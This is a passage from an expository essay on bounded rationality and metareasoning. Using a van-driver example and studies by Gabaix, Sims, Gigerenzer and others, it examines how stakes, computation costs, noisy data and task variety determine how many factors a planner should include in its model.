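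They also expect people to rely more on experience in familiar places. Someone crossing their hometown may think of a few useful landmarks before imagining any route. Experience can also mislead. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, note that a driver from North Dakota may have learned to watch for ice, while one from southern California may have learned to ignore it. They added such habits to value-guided construal and simulated a car on a road with two icy patches. With a moderate tendency to ignore ice, the car drove over the first patch but avoided the second, while with a strong tendency it drove over both and risked sliding into parked cars. They also used driving scenes recorded in real traffic, but the drivers they studied were simulated.

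People may also keep using a construal when a different one would be better for the next decision. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, attribute this to a second kind of effort, that of switching from one simplified model to another. They use it to explain functional fixedness, the tendency to see only an object's usual use.

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) observe in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that most research on human planning has used simpler tasks than AI research. In the maze and ball experiments, the experimenters chose every object beforehand, and nothing from outside the scene could affect the outcome. The results are therefore evidence that people include few factors in each decision, but they can't show how wide a range of factors people draw on across decisions. The rewards were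 also small. In the first maze experiment, people earned 10 cents for each maze they finished in time, and because the amount never changed, the experiment couldn't show whether they would include more obstacles for a larger reward.

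## How many factors pass the test, and what higher stakes change

When the reward grows, the number of factors a planner should add to its model depends on how important the next few factors are. *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (2014), by the economist Gabaix, offers a model in which each factor's importance can be measured. The planner starts by assuming that every factor has its average value, then decides how far to adjust each one toward its actual value. Most adjustments are too small to justify the effort, so the planner's model is "sparse", meaning that most factors stay at their defaults.

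### Where the cut-off falls

In Gabaix's main example, the planner chooses an amount a, such as a price or a length of time, and many factors affect the best choice:

U(a) = −½ (a − Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is how far factor i is from its average, and bᵢ is how much the best action changes when xᵢ rises by one unit. The loss grows with the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

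Suppose the van driver has already chosen a road and has to decide how much time to allow for the trip. The usual allowance is an hour, but traffic typically changes the best allowance by 6 minutes, rain by 3 and school holidays by 1. A driver who ignores a factor loses ½bᵢ²σᵢ² on average, where bᵢ is the change in the best allowance per unit of the factor and σᵢ² is the factor's variance. Gabaix measures a factor's importance as bᵢ²σᵢ², twice this loss, so traffic has an importance of 36, rain 9 and school holidays 1.

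The planner can also take a factor into account partially. It chooses a level of attention mᵢ between 0 and 1, and acts as if the factor's value were mᵢxᵢ. For each factor, it minimizes the remaining loss plus the cost of attention:

½ (1 − mᵢ)² bᵢ²σᵢ² + κmᵢ

where κ is the cost of full attention to one factor. The best level of attention is

mᵢ = max(0, 1 − κ / (bᵢ²σᵢ²))

If κ is 4, the driver gives traffic an attention of 0.89, rain 0.56 and school holidays none. On a day when the rain would justify 9 extra minutes, the driver allows 5. School holidays get no attention because the effort of even a little attention would outweigh the benefit. The driver leaves out every factor whose importance is κ or less.

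If the driver had to include each factor fully or leave it out, including it would save half its importance, so the cut-off would be 2κ. Traffic and rain would still pass. Gabaix prefers partial attention because it makes the planner's behavior change smoothly, and because choosing which factors to include under a fixed penalty can require comparing every combination. The cut-off exists because even the first bit of attention carries a penalty. If the penalty rose with the square of attention, a very small amount would carry almost no penalty, and the planner would give a little attention to every factor.

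A planner can apply the same idea to values it already has. Gabaix imagines someone calculating 20 − 5 + 600 + 12 − 232 + 3 − 10,000 + 454 − 2,000 in their head. They might keep only the 600, the 10,000 and the 2,000, which gives −11,400. The exact answer is −11,148, so using three of the nine numbers gives a result within about 2% of it.

This model is easier to work with than the decisions in earlier sections. When factors vary independently, the loss from ignoring several of them is the sum of the losses from ignoring each one, so there are no complements like the hidden coins and the planner can judge each factor separately. The planner can also adjust its action by any amount, so every factor with any effect would pass the test at high enough stakes. In a choice between two roads, modeling a factor that can't reverse the choice has no value, however high the stakes. The model therefore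 suits decisions about how much to do, and may exaggerate how many factors higher stakes add when the planner has only a few options.

### When the limit is on information

Christopher Sims proposed a related theory called rational inattention in 2003. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews the research that followed. In this theory, the planner can seek information in any form, but absorbing it uses processing capacity, and the amount used depends on how much uncertainty the information removes.

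Suppose a dispatcher sets the time allowances for two separate trips. Traffic affects one trip, with an importance of 36, and rain affects the other, with an importance of 9. Capacity is measured in bits, and a yes-or-no answer contains one bit if both answers are equally likely. If traffic and rain each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, one bit can reduce the variance of either to a quarter. A dispatcher with one bit or less should use it all on traffic and ignore rain. One full bit reduces traffic's remaining importance to 9, the same as rain's, so the dispatcher should divide any further capacity equally between the two.

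Sims originally assumed that the planner's capacity was fixed. If errors on both trips mattered a hundred times as much, both importances would rise a hundredfold, but the dispatcher would still divide the same capacity in the same way, so the model would include no more factors than before.

In many later versions, the planner can use more capacity at a price. For a single factor, Maćkowiak and colleagues derive an attention level of

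max(0, 1 − λ / (2rb²σ²))

where r is the stakes and λ is the price of information. This has the same form as Gabaix's result. Doubling the stakes has the same effect as halving the price, because attention depends only on the ratio between them.

The two theories differ when several factors affect one action. Gabaix points out that the planner in the pure form of Sims's theory then reduces its response to every factor by the same proportion, because it can ask about their combined effect. The van driver would ask only how long the trip will take today, and a rough answer would reflect traffic, rain and everything else that affects the trip. A driver with a good navigation app can do this, but someone must have modeled traffic and rain to build the app. A planner that makes its own predictions therefore still has to decide which factors to include.

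### Counting the factors

For a planner that considers factors one by one, the number that pass depends on the ratio of stakes to cost and on how quickly importance falls from the most important factor to the least. Suppose the stakes multiply every factor's importance and each factor costs the same to include. Then a factor passes if its importance times the ratio of stakes to cost is more than one.

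Importance might fall as one over the square of a factor's rank, giving 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. At a ratio of 100, the tenth factor is exactly on the cut-off, so the planner includes about 10. At a ratio of 10,000, it includes about 100.

Alternatively, importance might halve with each rank, giving 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. At a ratio of 100, the planner includes 6 factors, because the sixth passes (100/64 is more than one) and the seventh fails (100/128 is less). At a ratio of 10,000, it includes 13. Each doubling of the ratio adds about one factor.

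The same hundredfold increase in the ratio makes the model ten times as large in the first case but adds only seven factors in the second. The last column of the table applies to a planner that must work through every combination of yes-or-no factors. Importance falls as in the first case, but each factor takes twice as much computation to include as the one before it.

| Ratio of stakes to cost | Importance falls as one over rank squared | Importance halves with each rank | One over rank squared, with doubling costs |
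|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 9 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 13 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 19 | 13 |

Slow growth can therefore come from rising costs as well as from falling importance.

Even when the list grows from 10 factors to 100, the extra 90 account for only about 5% of the total importance of all the factors. A planner that leaves them out still gets most of the available benefit, and modeling them is worthwhile only because the stakes are so high.

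Importance can fall unevenly or not at all. If 100 factors each had an importance of 0.01, a planner would include none of them at a ratio of 99 and all of them at a ratio of 101. Gabaix shows that, whatever the pattern, the number of factors included can't exceed the total importance of all factors multiplied by the ratio, as long as each factor takes the same effort to include. In the halving case, the total importance is 1, so the limit at a ratio of 100 is 100 factors, though only 6 pass.

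How many factors are worth modeling depends on the decision. A few were enough for Dearden and Boutilier's coffee robot, but not for their robot with several separately rewarded tasks. A planner could not determine how many factors to include from only the stakes and the effort of modeling them.

### When costs grow with the stakes

Multiplying all the utilities in a decision by ten also multiplies the value of information by ten. The ratio of stakes to cost rises only if the cost is multiplied by less than ten.

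When the van's bridge is closed on 1% of days, knowing whether it is open saves an average of 0.4 minutes a trip, so a five-minute check isn't worthwhile. If a company sends ten vans over the bridge each morning and every van waits five minutes for the check, they save an average of 4 minutes between them and lose 50. Adding vans raises the stakes but leaves the ratio of time saved to time lost at 0.08.

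If a dispatcher can make the check before the vans are due to leave, it takes the same effort for any number of vans. Suppose that effort is worth 5 minutes of one van's time. The check would save 12 vans an average of 4.8 minutes in total, which isn't enough, but it would save 13 vans 5.2 minutes. The risk of a closure is the same as before, but with at least 13 vans it is worth including because one check serves the whole fleet.

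Most checks have both kinds of cost. If each van saves v minutes on average and loses d minutes by waiting, and the check also has a fixed cost of F, then checking is worthwhile for n vans when

n(v − d) > F

With a wait of 0.3 minutes per van and the same fixed cost of 5, the company needs 51 vans. With a wait of 0.4 minutes or more, no number of vans is enough.

As the stakes grow, the fixed cost matters less and the benefit–cost ratio approaches v/d, so the planner's model eventually stops growing. Suppose importance falls as one over rank squared, and that including a factor has a fixed cost of 1 plus a delay that loses a thousandth of the stakes. Raising the stakes from 100 to 10,000 increases the number of factors from 9 to 30, but raising them to 1,000,000 adds only one more.

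Higher stakes make delay more harmful in some decisions but not in others. Reading a survey report takes about as long for an expensive house as for a cheap one, so the buyer of the expensive house has more reason to read it closely. In the intensive-care case, the danger that raised the stakes also made delay more harmful. So we can't assume that a planner should model more factors in an emergency than in an ordinary decision.

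In one version of his model, Gabaix replaces the fixed cost of attending to a factor, κ, with a set fraction of the total importance of all the factors. If the fraction is 1%, the planner includes each factor that accounts for more than 1% of the total. Whatever the stakes, that means 7 factors if importance falls as one over rank squared and 6 if it halves with each rank. His reason for the change is that κ is an amount of utility, so it should double if we measure utility in units half the size. But a change of units would rescale any cost, including a fixed one, so this doesn't show that thinking becomes more costly when more is at stake. Gabaix recommends the version with a fixed κ for explaining why people think little about small decisions.

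Higher stakes can also come from new outcomes, as when a van that usually carries bricks has to carry medicine. The driver now has to worry about heat as well as delay, so the temperature in the back of the van becomes a factor. Making delays more harmful could not have made temperature matter.

### Do people attend to what matters most?

*Behavioral Inattention* (Gabaix, 2017) compares ten estimates of how much people account for something easy to overlook, such as a tax that isn't on the price tag. An estimate of 1 means people respond to it as strongly as they would to an equal change in the main price, and 0 means they ignore it. At 0.35, for example, shoppers treat a 70-cent tax on a $10 item as if it were about 25 cents.

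| What people might overlook | Size relative to the main price or quantity | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping costs for iPods on eBay | 3% | 0.00 |
| Sales tax on beer | 4% | 0.06 |
| Sales tax in a laboratory shop | 7% | 0.25 |
| Sales tax in a grocery store | 7% | 0.35 |
| A used car's mileage after the first digit | 10% | 0.69 |
| Shipping costs for CDs on eBay, lower case | 24% | 0.55 |
| Company earnings news on Fridays | 30% | 0.41 |
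| Company earnings news | 30% | 0.54 |
| Shipping costs for CDs on eBay, higher case | 38% | 0.82 |
| A car's future gasoline costs | 58% | 0.76 |

The average is 0.44, and attention generally rises with relative size, as the sparse model predicts. The increase is uneven, perhaps because the estimates come from different products, people and methods. Gabaix fitted a version of his attention formula to the estimates and found a cut-off of 3%, below which people ignore a charge completely.

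This version assumes that the cost of attention is proportional to the size of the decision. A $3 charge on a $100 purchase and a $3,000 charge on a $100,000 purchase are therefore both exactly at the cut-off. If so, people who spend a thousand times as much will still ignore charges of less than 3%. The estimates can't confirm this because they compare charges of different relative sizes. A better test would compare the same percentage charge on cheap and expensive versions of one product.

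The used-car market comes close to such a test. Gabaix reports that Busse and colleagues studied more than 22 million sales and found that buyers paid less attention to the later digits of the mileage when cars were older or cheaper. This could be because less money was at stake, but older cars have also usually been driven farther, so the later digits are a smaller part of their mileage.

Each estimate concerns a single detail, so none shows how many factors a buyer considers. The estimates are also averages over many people, so an attention of 0.35 could mean that about a third of shoppers fully include the tax and the rest ignore it, or that every shopper partially includes it.

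*Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (Conlon, 2025) measured attention to several factors within one decision. Participants repeatedly chose between two options. One paid a certain amount of money and included a lottery. The other paid the total value of three types of coin and three colored boxes. Most participants could correctly state what every coin and box was worth, so when they failed to respond to one, they were not using what they knew.

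Participants responded most to the certain payment, which varied most and was most often decisive. This fits Gabaix's model. But they responded only about half as strongly to the boxes as to the coins, although the two were equally important. Conlon then showed some participants a message stating the value of one coin or box. Most already knew this value, and Conlon had told them that the message was chosen at random. Their response to that coin or box still rose by 69%, while their response to the others fell by 10%. Together, the losses were three-quarters as large as the gain. This suggests that participants had a limited amount of attention and mostly moved it from one factor to another, though the experiment didn't test whether higher pay would have increased that amount.

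Conlon also found that people who leave out a factor may not replace it with its average value, which is what Gabaix assumes they do. On average, participants thought the lottery had a 27% chance of paying out, but the true chance was about 10%. Telling them the true odds should have made the option with the lottery less attractive, but it raised the share who chose it by 5 percentage points. Many had apparently been treating the lottery as worth nothing until the message reminded them of it.

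A neglected factor matters more if the planner counts it as zero instead of using its average. If the factor's average value is μ, its importance becomes b²(σ² + μ²) instead of b²σ². For example, a monthly fee that never changes has no importance in Gabaix's version, because a planner that uses the average is always right about it. But someone who forgets that the fee exists is counting it as zero, and could lose a lot of money.

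### Paying people more

If people's capacity for attention were fixed, as Sims first assumed, paying them more for correct answers in a single task could not make them more accurate, because they would already be using their best approach even for a small reward. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* by reanalyzing earlier experiments. In one, participants looked at 100 red and blue balls and judged whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer gave them a chance of winning a fixed prize. As that chance rose from 5% to 95%, their accuracy rose from 67% to 75%.

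Caplin and colleagues also found clear evidence against fixed capacity when people had to count balls or say which shape appeared most often, but not when they had to judge the size of an angle. Recounting balls usually helps, while looking longer at an angle may not help much. Whether higher stakes improve a decision therefore depends partly on whether extra effort helps.

In *Attention and Social Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2026) had 600 people judge whether a grid of 225 balls contained more orange or more purple ones. Those paid 5 cents per correct answer were right 63% of the time, and those paid $1.25 were right 69%. The better-paid group probably counted more balls or counted more carefully. Either would be more computation on a factor already in the model, so the result doesn't show that higher pay adds new factors.

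A later stage of the experiment did involve a factor that people could include or ignore, which was how much other participants had been paid. Another 393 participants learned how much the earlier ones had earned for each correct answer, and estimated how accurate those earlier participants had been. Only 55% expected the better-paid people to be more accurate. When two earlier answers conflicted, participants gave more weight to the better-paid person's answer only 42% of the time. The information about pay took almost no effort to find, but many participants failed to use it properly.

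A planner that follows the rule should also be willing to pay more to make a task easier when the reward for accuracy is higher. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, tested this by varying the reward and asking people how much they would pay for an easier task. People offered more when the reward was higher, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly judged how much effort attention takes them. Experience and feedback didn't necessarily correct the error. So even where higher stakes increase attention, people may respond less than the rule recommends.

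Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), tested a much larger increase in pay. They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, and randomly offered either about $1.30 or about $130, more than the typical student's monthly income, for a correct answer. The students took 39% longer when offered the larger sum.

One problem was to work out how likely it is that a woman with a positive test result has breast cancer. One percent of women have the disease, and the test is positive for 80% of women who have it and 9.6% of women who don't. The answer is about 8%, but people who ignore how rare the disease is give much higher figures. Enke and colleagues also used a version that gave counts of women instead of percentages, with a diagram. The table gives the share of correct answers for each type of problem and the largest increase consistent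 with the data at 95% confidence.

| Problem | Correct at $1.30 | Correct at $130 | Largest plausible increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% | 18 |
| Medical test and similar, as percentages | 11% | 8% | 4 |
| Medical test and similar, as numbers of people | 25% | 33% | 18 |
| Logic puzzle with abstract cards | 19% | 14% | 3 |
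| Logic puzzle about the drinking age | 59% | 62% | 14 |

Only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically clear. In another task, irrelevant numbers influenced the students' estimates as much at high pay as at low pay.

The medical test comes closest to measuring which factors the students modeled, because all the necessary facts were on the screen for them to use or ignore. When the problem used percentages, students who could win $130 were less likely than those who could win $1.30 to ignore the rarity of the disease completely. But they did no better in this respect than students offered no bonus, and the version with numbers of people showed no similar effect. Some students may have added the missing factor to their model without knowing how to combine it with the others. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence that higher pay did little to improve accuracy, but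 weaker evidence about how many factors the students considered.

It is also hard to tell whether the students stopped thinking too soon. Within each pay level, an extra minute on a problem was associated with about a one-percentage-point higher chance of a correct answer. Enke and colleagues paid the bonus on one of two questions, so if the extra minute caused the improvement, it was worth about 65 cents to a student who could win $130. At that rate, a student could earn a typical month's income in about three hours. By this calculation, the students should have spent much longer, but they spent only about 72 seconds more on each question than students offered $1.30.

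Enke and colleagues suspect that more time would have helped little, because these problems require the right way of looking at them. The students may also have seen no reason to continue. Their confidence on the logic puzzles averaged 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, although most got the abstract version wrong. A planner that is confident in its answer will estimate that further thinking is worth almost nothing, and even a hundred times that estimate may still be too small to justify another minute of thought.

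## What cheaper computation changes

Higher stakes raise the benefit of including a factor, while cheaper computation lowers only some of the cost. Poh and Horvitz subtracted both the cost of making a refinement and the cost of solving the larger model. The cost of making a refinement can include gathering data as well as building the model. A planner that learns from limited data also risks a loss that neither cost covers. Suppose the van driver is considering adding rain to the model that sets the time allowance for a trip.

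| Part of the cost | What it involves for rain | Effect of cheaper computation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Recording the weather and travel time on many days, and checking today's forecast | Helps only with searching records that already exist |
| Representing the factor | Deciding which roads rain slows down, and storing the result | Lowers the cost if a program can do the work |
| Solving the larger problem | Working out the best plan for each kind of weather | Lowers the cost directly |
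| Estimation error | Allowing the wrong time because a few rainy days were unusual | Hardly any |

A fast program might read ten years of the harbor's logs in a minute and work out how often the bridge closes. If nobody kept logs, the driver has to wait and count closures, however fast the program is.

### How many factors a larger budget allows

Suppose a planner that can handle 20 factors gets a thousand times as much computation. If each added factor doubles the work, the planner can add about 10 more, for a total of 30, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. If the work is proportional to the number of pairs of factors, it can handle about 600 factors. If the work is proportional to the number of factors, it can handle 20,000.

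Which case applies depends largely on how the factors interact. If the effect of any factor could depend on all the others, each new factor doubles the work, because the planner must consider every combination. But if rain adds 3 minutes to a trip and roadworks add 5, whatever else is happening, the average total delay is the sum of the average delays, and each new factor adds just one term.

Many problems fall between these extremes. Suppose twenty yes-or-no factors form five groups of four, and the delays from different groups add up. The planner can then work through the 16 combinations in each group separately, or 80 in all, instead of more than a million.

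A planner can also use approximate methods. For example, the driver's phone could simulate 10,000 trips on each road, choosing the state of every factor at random according to its probability, and compare the average times. The number of trips needed for a given accuracy depends on how much travel times vary, not on how many factors make them vary. Simulating 20 factors therefore takes only about twice as much work as simulating 10, even though 20 factors have 1,024 times as many combinations. However, 10,000 trips will probably not include a disaster that happens one day in a million. The planner must also choose which plans to simulate, and a trip with 20 forks in the road has more than a million possible routes.

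A planner that follows the rule may not use its whole budget. If computation is the only cost, making it a thousand times cheaper has the same effect as raising the stakes a thousandfold. The planner should then add only about ten factors if each is half as important as the one before, or about five if the work also doubles with each factor.

Cheaper computation also makes it easier to decide what to leave out of a planner's model. In some of Chen and colleagues' mazes, making that decision took more effort than including everything.

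### When ignoring information improves predictions

In all these examples, a factor that could improve the decision would be worth including if data and computation were free. However, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate, even when using it would take no time or effort.

Their main example is a method called take-the-best. Suppose someone has to guess which of two cities is larger. They check one clue at a time, such as whether a city has a soccer team in the top league, starting with the clue that has most often been right when it favored one city. They stop at the first clue that favors one of the cities and choose that city.

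Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 data sets from subjects such as biology and economics. They fitted each method to part of the data and tested it on the rest. Regression fitted the original data better, but take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately, using an average of 2.4 clues compared with regression's 7.7.

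Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this by dividing the error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and a method's average prediction across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another, and noise is variation that no method could predict. A method that can fit many patterns has little bias, but it may also fit chance patterns in its sample, which increases variance.

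For example, they fitted curves to random samples of 30 days from London's temperature record for 2000. Curves that could have more bends fitted those 30 days better, but a fairly simple curve with at most three bends best predicted the temperature on new days. More flexible curves predicted less well because they followed chance warm and cold days in the sample.

The driver's time allowance involves the same trade-off. In the earlier example, traffic had an importance of 36, rain 9 and school holidays 1, measured in squared minutes. Suppose the driver has to learn these effects from past trips, and other causes typically change the best allowance by 10 minutes. Estimating an effect from n trips then adds roughly 100/n to the average squared error. After 5 trips the added error is 20, so including traffic helps, but including rain makes the allowance less accurate. After 20 trips the added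 error is 5, and rain is worth including. School holidays are worth including only after more than 100 trips.

A faster computer changes none of these figures. Higher stakes don't help either, because they multiply the harm from a bad estimate and the harm from leaving the factor out by the same amount.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods on the city problem. Take-the-best did at least as well when they trained the methods on up to 40% of the cities, but worse when they trained them on more. Brighton found that this test had favored methods that memorized the training cities. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size. But in an artificial problem with unrelated clues, Gigerenzer and Brighton found that take-the-best did worse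 than a version that accounted for how the clues were related. All these methods also learned each problem from scratch, so the results are weaker evidence about a planner that already knows a lot about similar problems.

### What an ideal agent would do with a noisy factor

Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument seems to contradict Good's theorem that free information never leaves an ideal agent worse off in expectation. A Bayesian would reply that the driver mistakenly takes an unreliable estimate at face value, while an ideal agent would discount it.

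Suppose the driver doesn't know how much rain matters, but similar effects have an average importance of 9. After five trips, the best approach is to multiply the estimated effect of rain by 9/(9 + 20), or about 0.31. The average squared error due to rain is then 6.2, compared with 9 if the driver ignored rain and 20 if the driver used the undiscounted estimate.

In general, if a factor has an expected importance of I and its raw estimate would add an error of v, discounting the estimate properly reduces the average squared error by

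I² / (I + v)

This is always positive, so an ideal agent is never worse off for including a factor, even when the data is noisy. But noise does reduce the benefit. After five trips, including rain reduces the error by 2.8, rather than the 9 it would with unlimited data. Including school holidays reduces it by 0.05 rather than 1, so if including them took even a small effort, that would justify leaving them out.

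This reply depends on the driver starting with reasonable expectations. If the driver thought that such effects were typically ten times as large as they are, the discount would be only 2%. The error due to rain would then be about 19, more than twice what it would be if the driver ignored rain. Good's theorem concerns an agent judging by its own probabilities, and it doesn't guarantee that those probabilities match the world. Take-the-best can do better than a method that uses more information if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the problem.

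Cheaper computation can help a planner choose how much to discount its estimates. For example, the planner could try many discounts and keep the one that best predicts trips it has set aside for testing. This makes better use of the data, but it doesn't give the planner more trips to learn from.

### How far ahead to plan

A planner's horizon is how far into the future it counts the consequences of its actions. A longer horizon can bring in factors that matter only later, such as whether the van will need fuel tomorrow, but it usually takes more computation. Cheaper computation therefore makes longer horizons more practical, but they don't always improve the plan. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a planner that learned its model from little data can do better with a horizon shorter than the period over which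 its performance is measured, even if computation is unlimited.

One test used 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and two actions. The planner's goal was to maximize rewards over roughly 100 steps, and it learned its model from 5 to 50 random ten-step sequences. The best planning horizon was often shorter than 100 steps, and it tended to lengthen as the planner got more data.

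The reason is similar to the one for the London temperatures. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and these problems have 1,024 possible policies. With a horizon of one step, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so normally only one policy can look best. With a long enough horizon, at least 256 policies could be best, depending on which states the actions lead to. A planner with little data may then choose a policy that looks good only because of errors in the model.

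Jiang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the resulting loss, which holds with high probability when the planner knows the rewards but has to learn where actions lead. In terms of horizons, it is

loss ≤ R(T − H) + 2RH² √(k / 2n)

R is the largest possible reward per step, T is the period the planner cares about, and H is its planning horizon. The planner has tried each action in each state n times, and k grows slowly with the size of the problem and the number of policies that could look best.

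The first term is the loss from not looking far enough ahead, and the second is the loss from errors in the model. Quadrupling the data halves the second term. If k stayed the same, the horizon that minimizes the limit would then double, up to a maximum of T. The formula does not include computing power.

Later work mostly supports this. *POMRL* (2022) also found that more data reduced the loss and lengthened the best horizon. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) divided the loss into bias and variance and noted that the variance tends to zero as data accumulate. Their results suggest that a shorter horizon may help when the planner can't observe the full state.

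*HaM-World* (2026) shows the effect in a planner that uses a neural network to predict the results of its actions. On all four control tasks tested, the planner did best when it looked between 6 and 14 steps ahead. Looking 20 steps ahead took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long as looking the usual 6. It still improved results when balancing a pole on a cart, but made them 9% to 86% worse on the other three tasks because prediction errors built up from step to step.

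Looking further ahead may not be worthwhile. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines an "effective planning horizon" for deciding when to charge and discharge a battery, beyond which even an exact forecast adds no profit.

When the model's errors keep the best horizon short, the planner needs better data to extend it. Computation can supply the data if the planner knows the rules exactly, as in chess, where a program can play as many games against itself as its computing power allows. The van driver can also simulate thousands of trips, but if the model has the wrong closure rate for the bridge, every simulation will use that wrong rate.

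### How fast computation is growing

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) estimates the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times over a year, according to *Data Insights* from the research group Epoch AI. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

If computing capacity grew 4.6 times a year, a thousandfold increase would take about four and a half years. A planner whose budget grew at this rate could add about two factors to its model each year if each one doubled the work, or include 4.6 times as many each year if the work grew in proportion to the number of factors. But total capacity can grow without giving each decision a larger budget, because people also use AI for more decisions. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens,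 the small units of text that language models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply.

Prices are a better guide to the cost of a single decision. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of advanced science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could do the same for 0.04 cents a question. Much of the fall comes from better models, not cheaper computing. The price of a given score also falls more slowly over time, from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it to about 5-fold a year two years later.

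In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used posted prices from across the market, adjusted for model quality, and found that prices fell much more slowly, by about half each year. The price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models reason at length before answering and their token use rose faster than the price per token fell.

A planner should think more when computation is cheaper, so a model that then generates more tokens is consistent with rational metareasoning. But the token count doesn't show whether the model is considering more factors, considering the same ones more carefully, or wasting effort.

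### A world larger than any planner

The computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue that the world will always be vastly more complex than any agent, however much the agent grows. They call this the "big world hypothesis". According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they conclude that an agent must continuously update its approximations and that training on synthetic data is "a big mistake".

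One reason to accept the hypothesis is that a planner is part of the world it models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) points out that a complete model of the world would have to include the planner in full detail. The planner's model of itself would then be as large as the whole planner, leaving no room for anything else.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, give a mathematical version of this hypothesis. They consider worlds such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn black or white according to the state of their neighbors. Patterns in this grid can form a computer and so, in principle, an agent, which occupies a finite part of the grid. They prove that such an agent, whatever its capacity, faces a problem that has infinitely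 many possible states and that it can observe only in part.

The hypothesis rules out a complete model, but it doesn't imply that a planner's model will stay small. A planner in a big world could keep adding factors for as long as including them took fewer and fewer resources, whereas in a small world it would eventually run out of factors to add. How many it should add still depends on their importance, and most of the world's details may be as irrelevant to a decision as the color of the bridge's paint.

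Lewandowski and colleagues also conclude that an agent in a big world does worse if it stops learning. This partly follows from their scoring, which measures how much continued learning improves an agent's predictions. A more ordinary reason to keep learning is that the world changes and old data become misleading. Cheaper computation may even speed this up. If every driver in the city starts using a better route planner, last year's traffic patterns may no longer apply.

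A planner in a changing world may therefore never have enough relevant data, no matter how long it collects data. Suppose the van makes 250 trips a year and records more than a year old are useless. The raw estimate of each effect will always add an error of at least 100/250, or 0.4. If a factor's importance is below 0.4, even a driver who discounts the estimate perfectly will get less than half the benefit the factor would bring with unlimited data.

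## What a wider range of tasks changes

It takes the same effort to go through ten years of the harbor's logs and find out how often the bridge closes whether the van driver uses the result once or every day. Similarly, a planner can learn about a factor once and use the result in many tasks. Learning about the factor can then be worthwhile even if no single task has higher stakes and computation takes as much effort as before.

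### Learning once and using many times

Suppose a factor is useful in one task in 100, adds 5 units of utility each time, and takes effort equivalent to 20 units to learn about. For a single task, the expected gain is 0.05 units, so learning about the factor isn't worth the effort. Over 1,000 tasks, the factor is useful about ten times, and the total gain of about 50 units exceeds the effort. The planner breaks even at 400 tasks.

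Suppose there are 1,000 factors like this one, each useful in a different selection of tasks. A planner that will face 1,000 tasks should learn about all the factors. But the average task needs only ten of them, and very few tasks need more than 20. The planner's stored knowledge is then about 100 times as large as its typical active model.

Knowledge that a planner has already stored still takes some effort to use. If C is the cost of learning about the factor, the planner should do so when

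N [ p(v − u) − k ] > C

N is the number of tasks, p is the share of them in which the factor is useful, and v is the gain each time it is useful. u is the effort of using the factor, and k is the effort of checking, in every task, whether it matters. If u is 1 and k is 0, the planner needs more than 500 tasks instead of 400. If k is 0.03, it needs more than 2,000. If k is 0.04 or more, no number of tasks is enough, because the effort of checking cancels the entire gain from the factor.

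Knowledge can also go out of date. If the factor stays useful for only 300 tasks, the planner will use it about three times, for a gain of 15, which is less than the 20 it required.

The range of tasks has a different effect from the number of tasks. Suppose the planner has 1,000 tasks divided equally into several kinds, and each kind has its own factor, which is worth 5 each time it is used. If learning a factor takes effort equivalent to 20 on the same scale, the factor has to be useful more than four times. With 10 kinds of task, the planner should learn all 10 factors, and with 100 kinds it should learn all 100. With 500 kinds, it should learn none, because each factor would be useful only twice. A wider range of tasks therefore broadens what the planner should store only if it has enough tasks of each kind, or if the kinds have factors in common. The state of the bridge, for example,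 matters whatever the van is carrying.

### How much of the world a set of tasks requires

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define exactly what a model may leave out for a given set of tasks. They start from a calculation that planning programs repeat many times. A value function, v, gives each state a number for how good the planner's prospects are from there. For a policy π, the program works out

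T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

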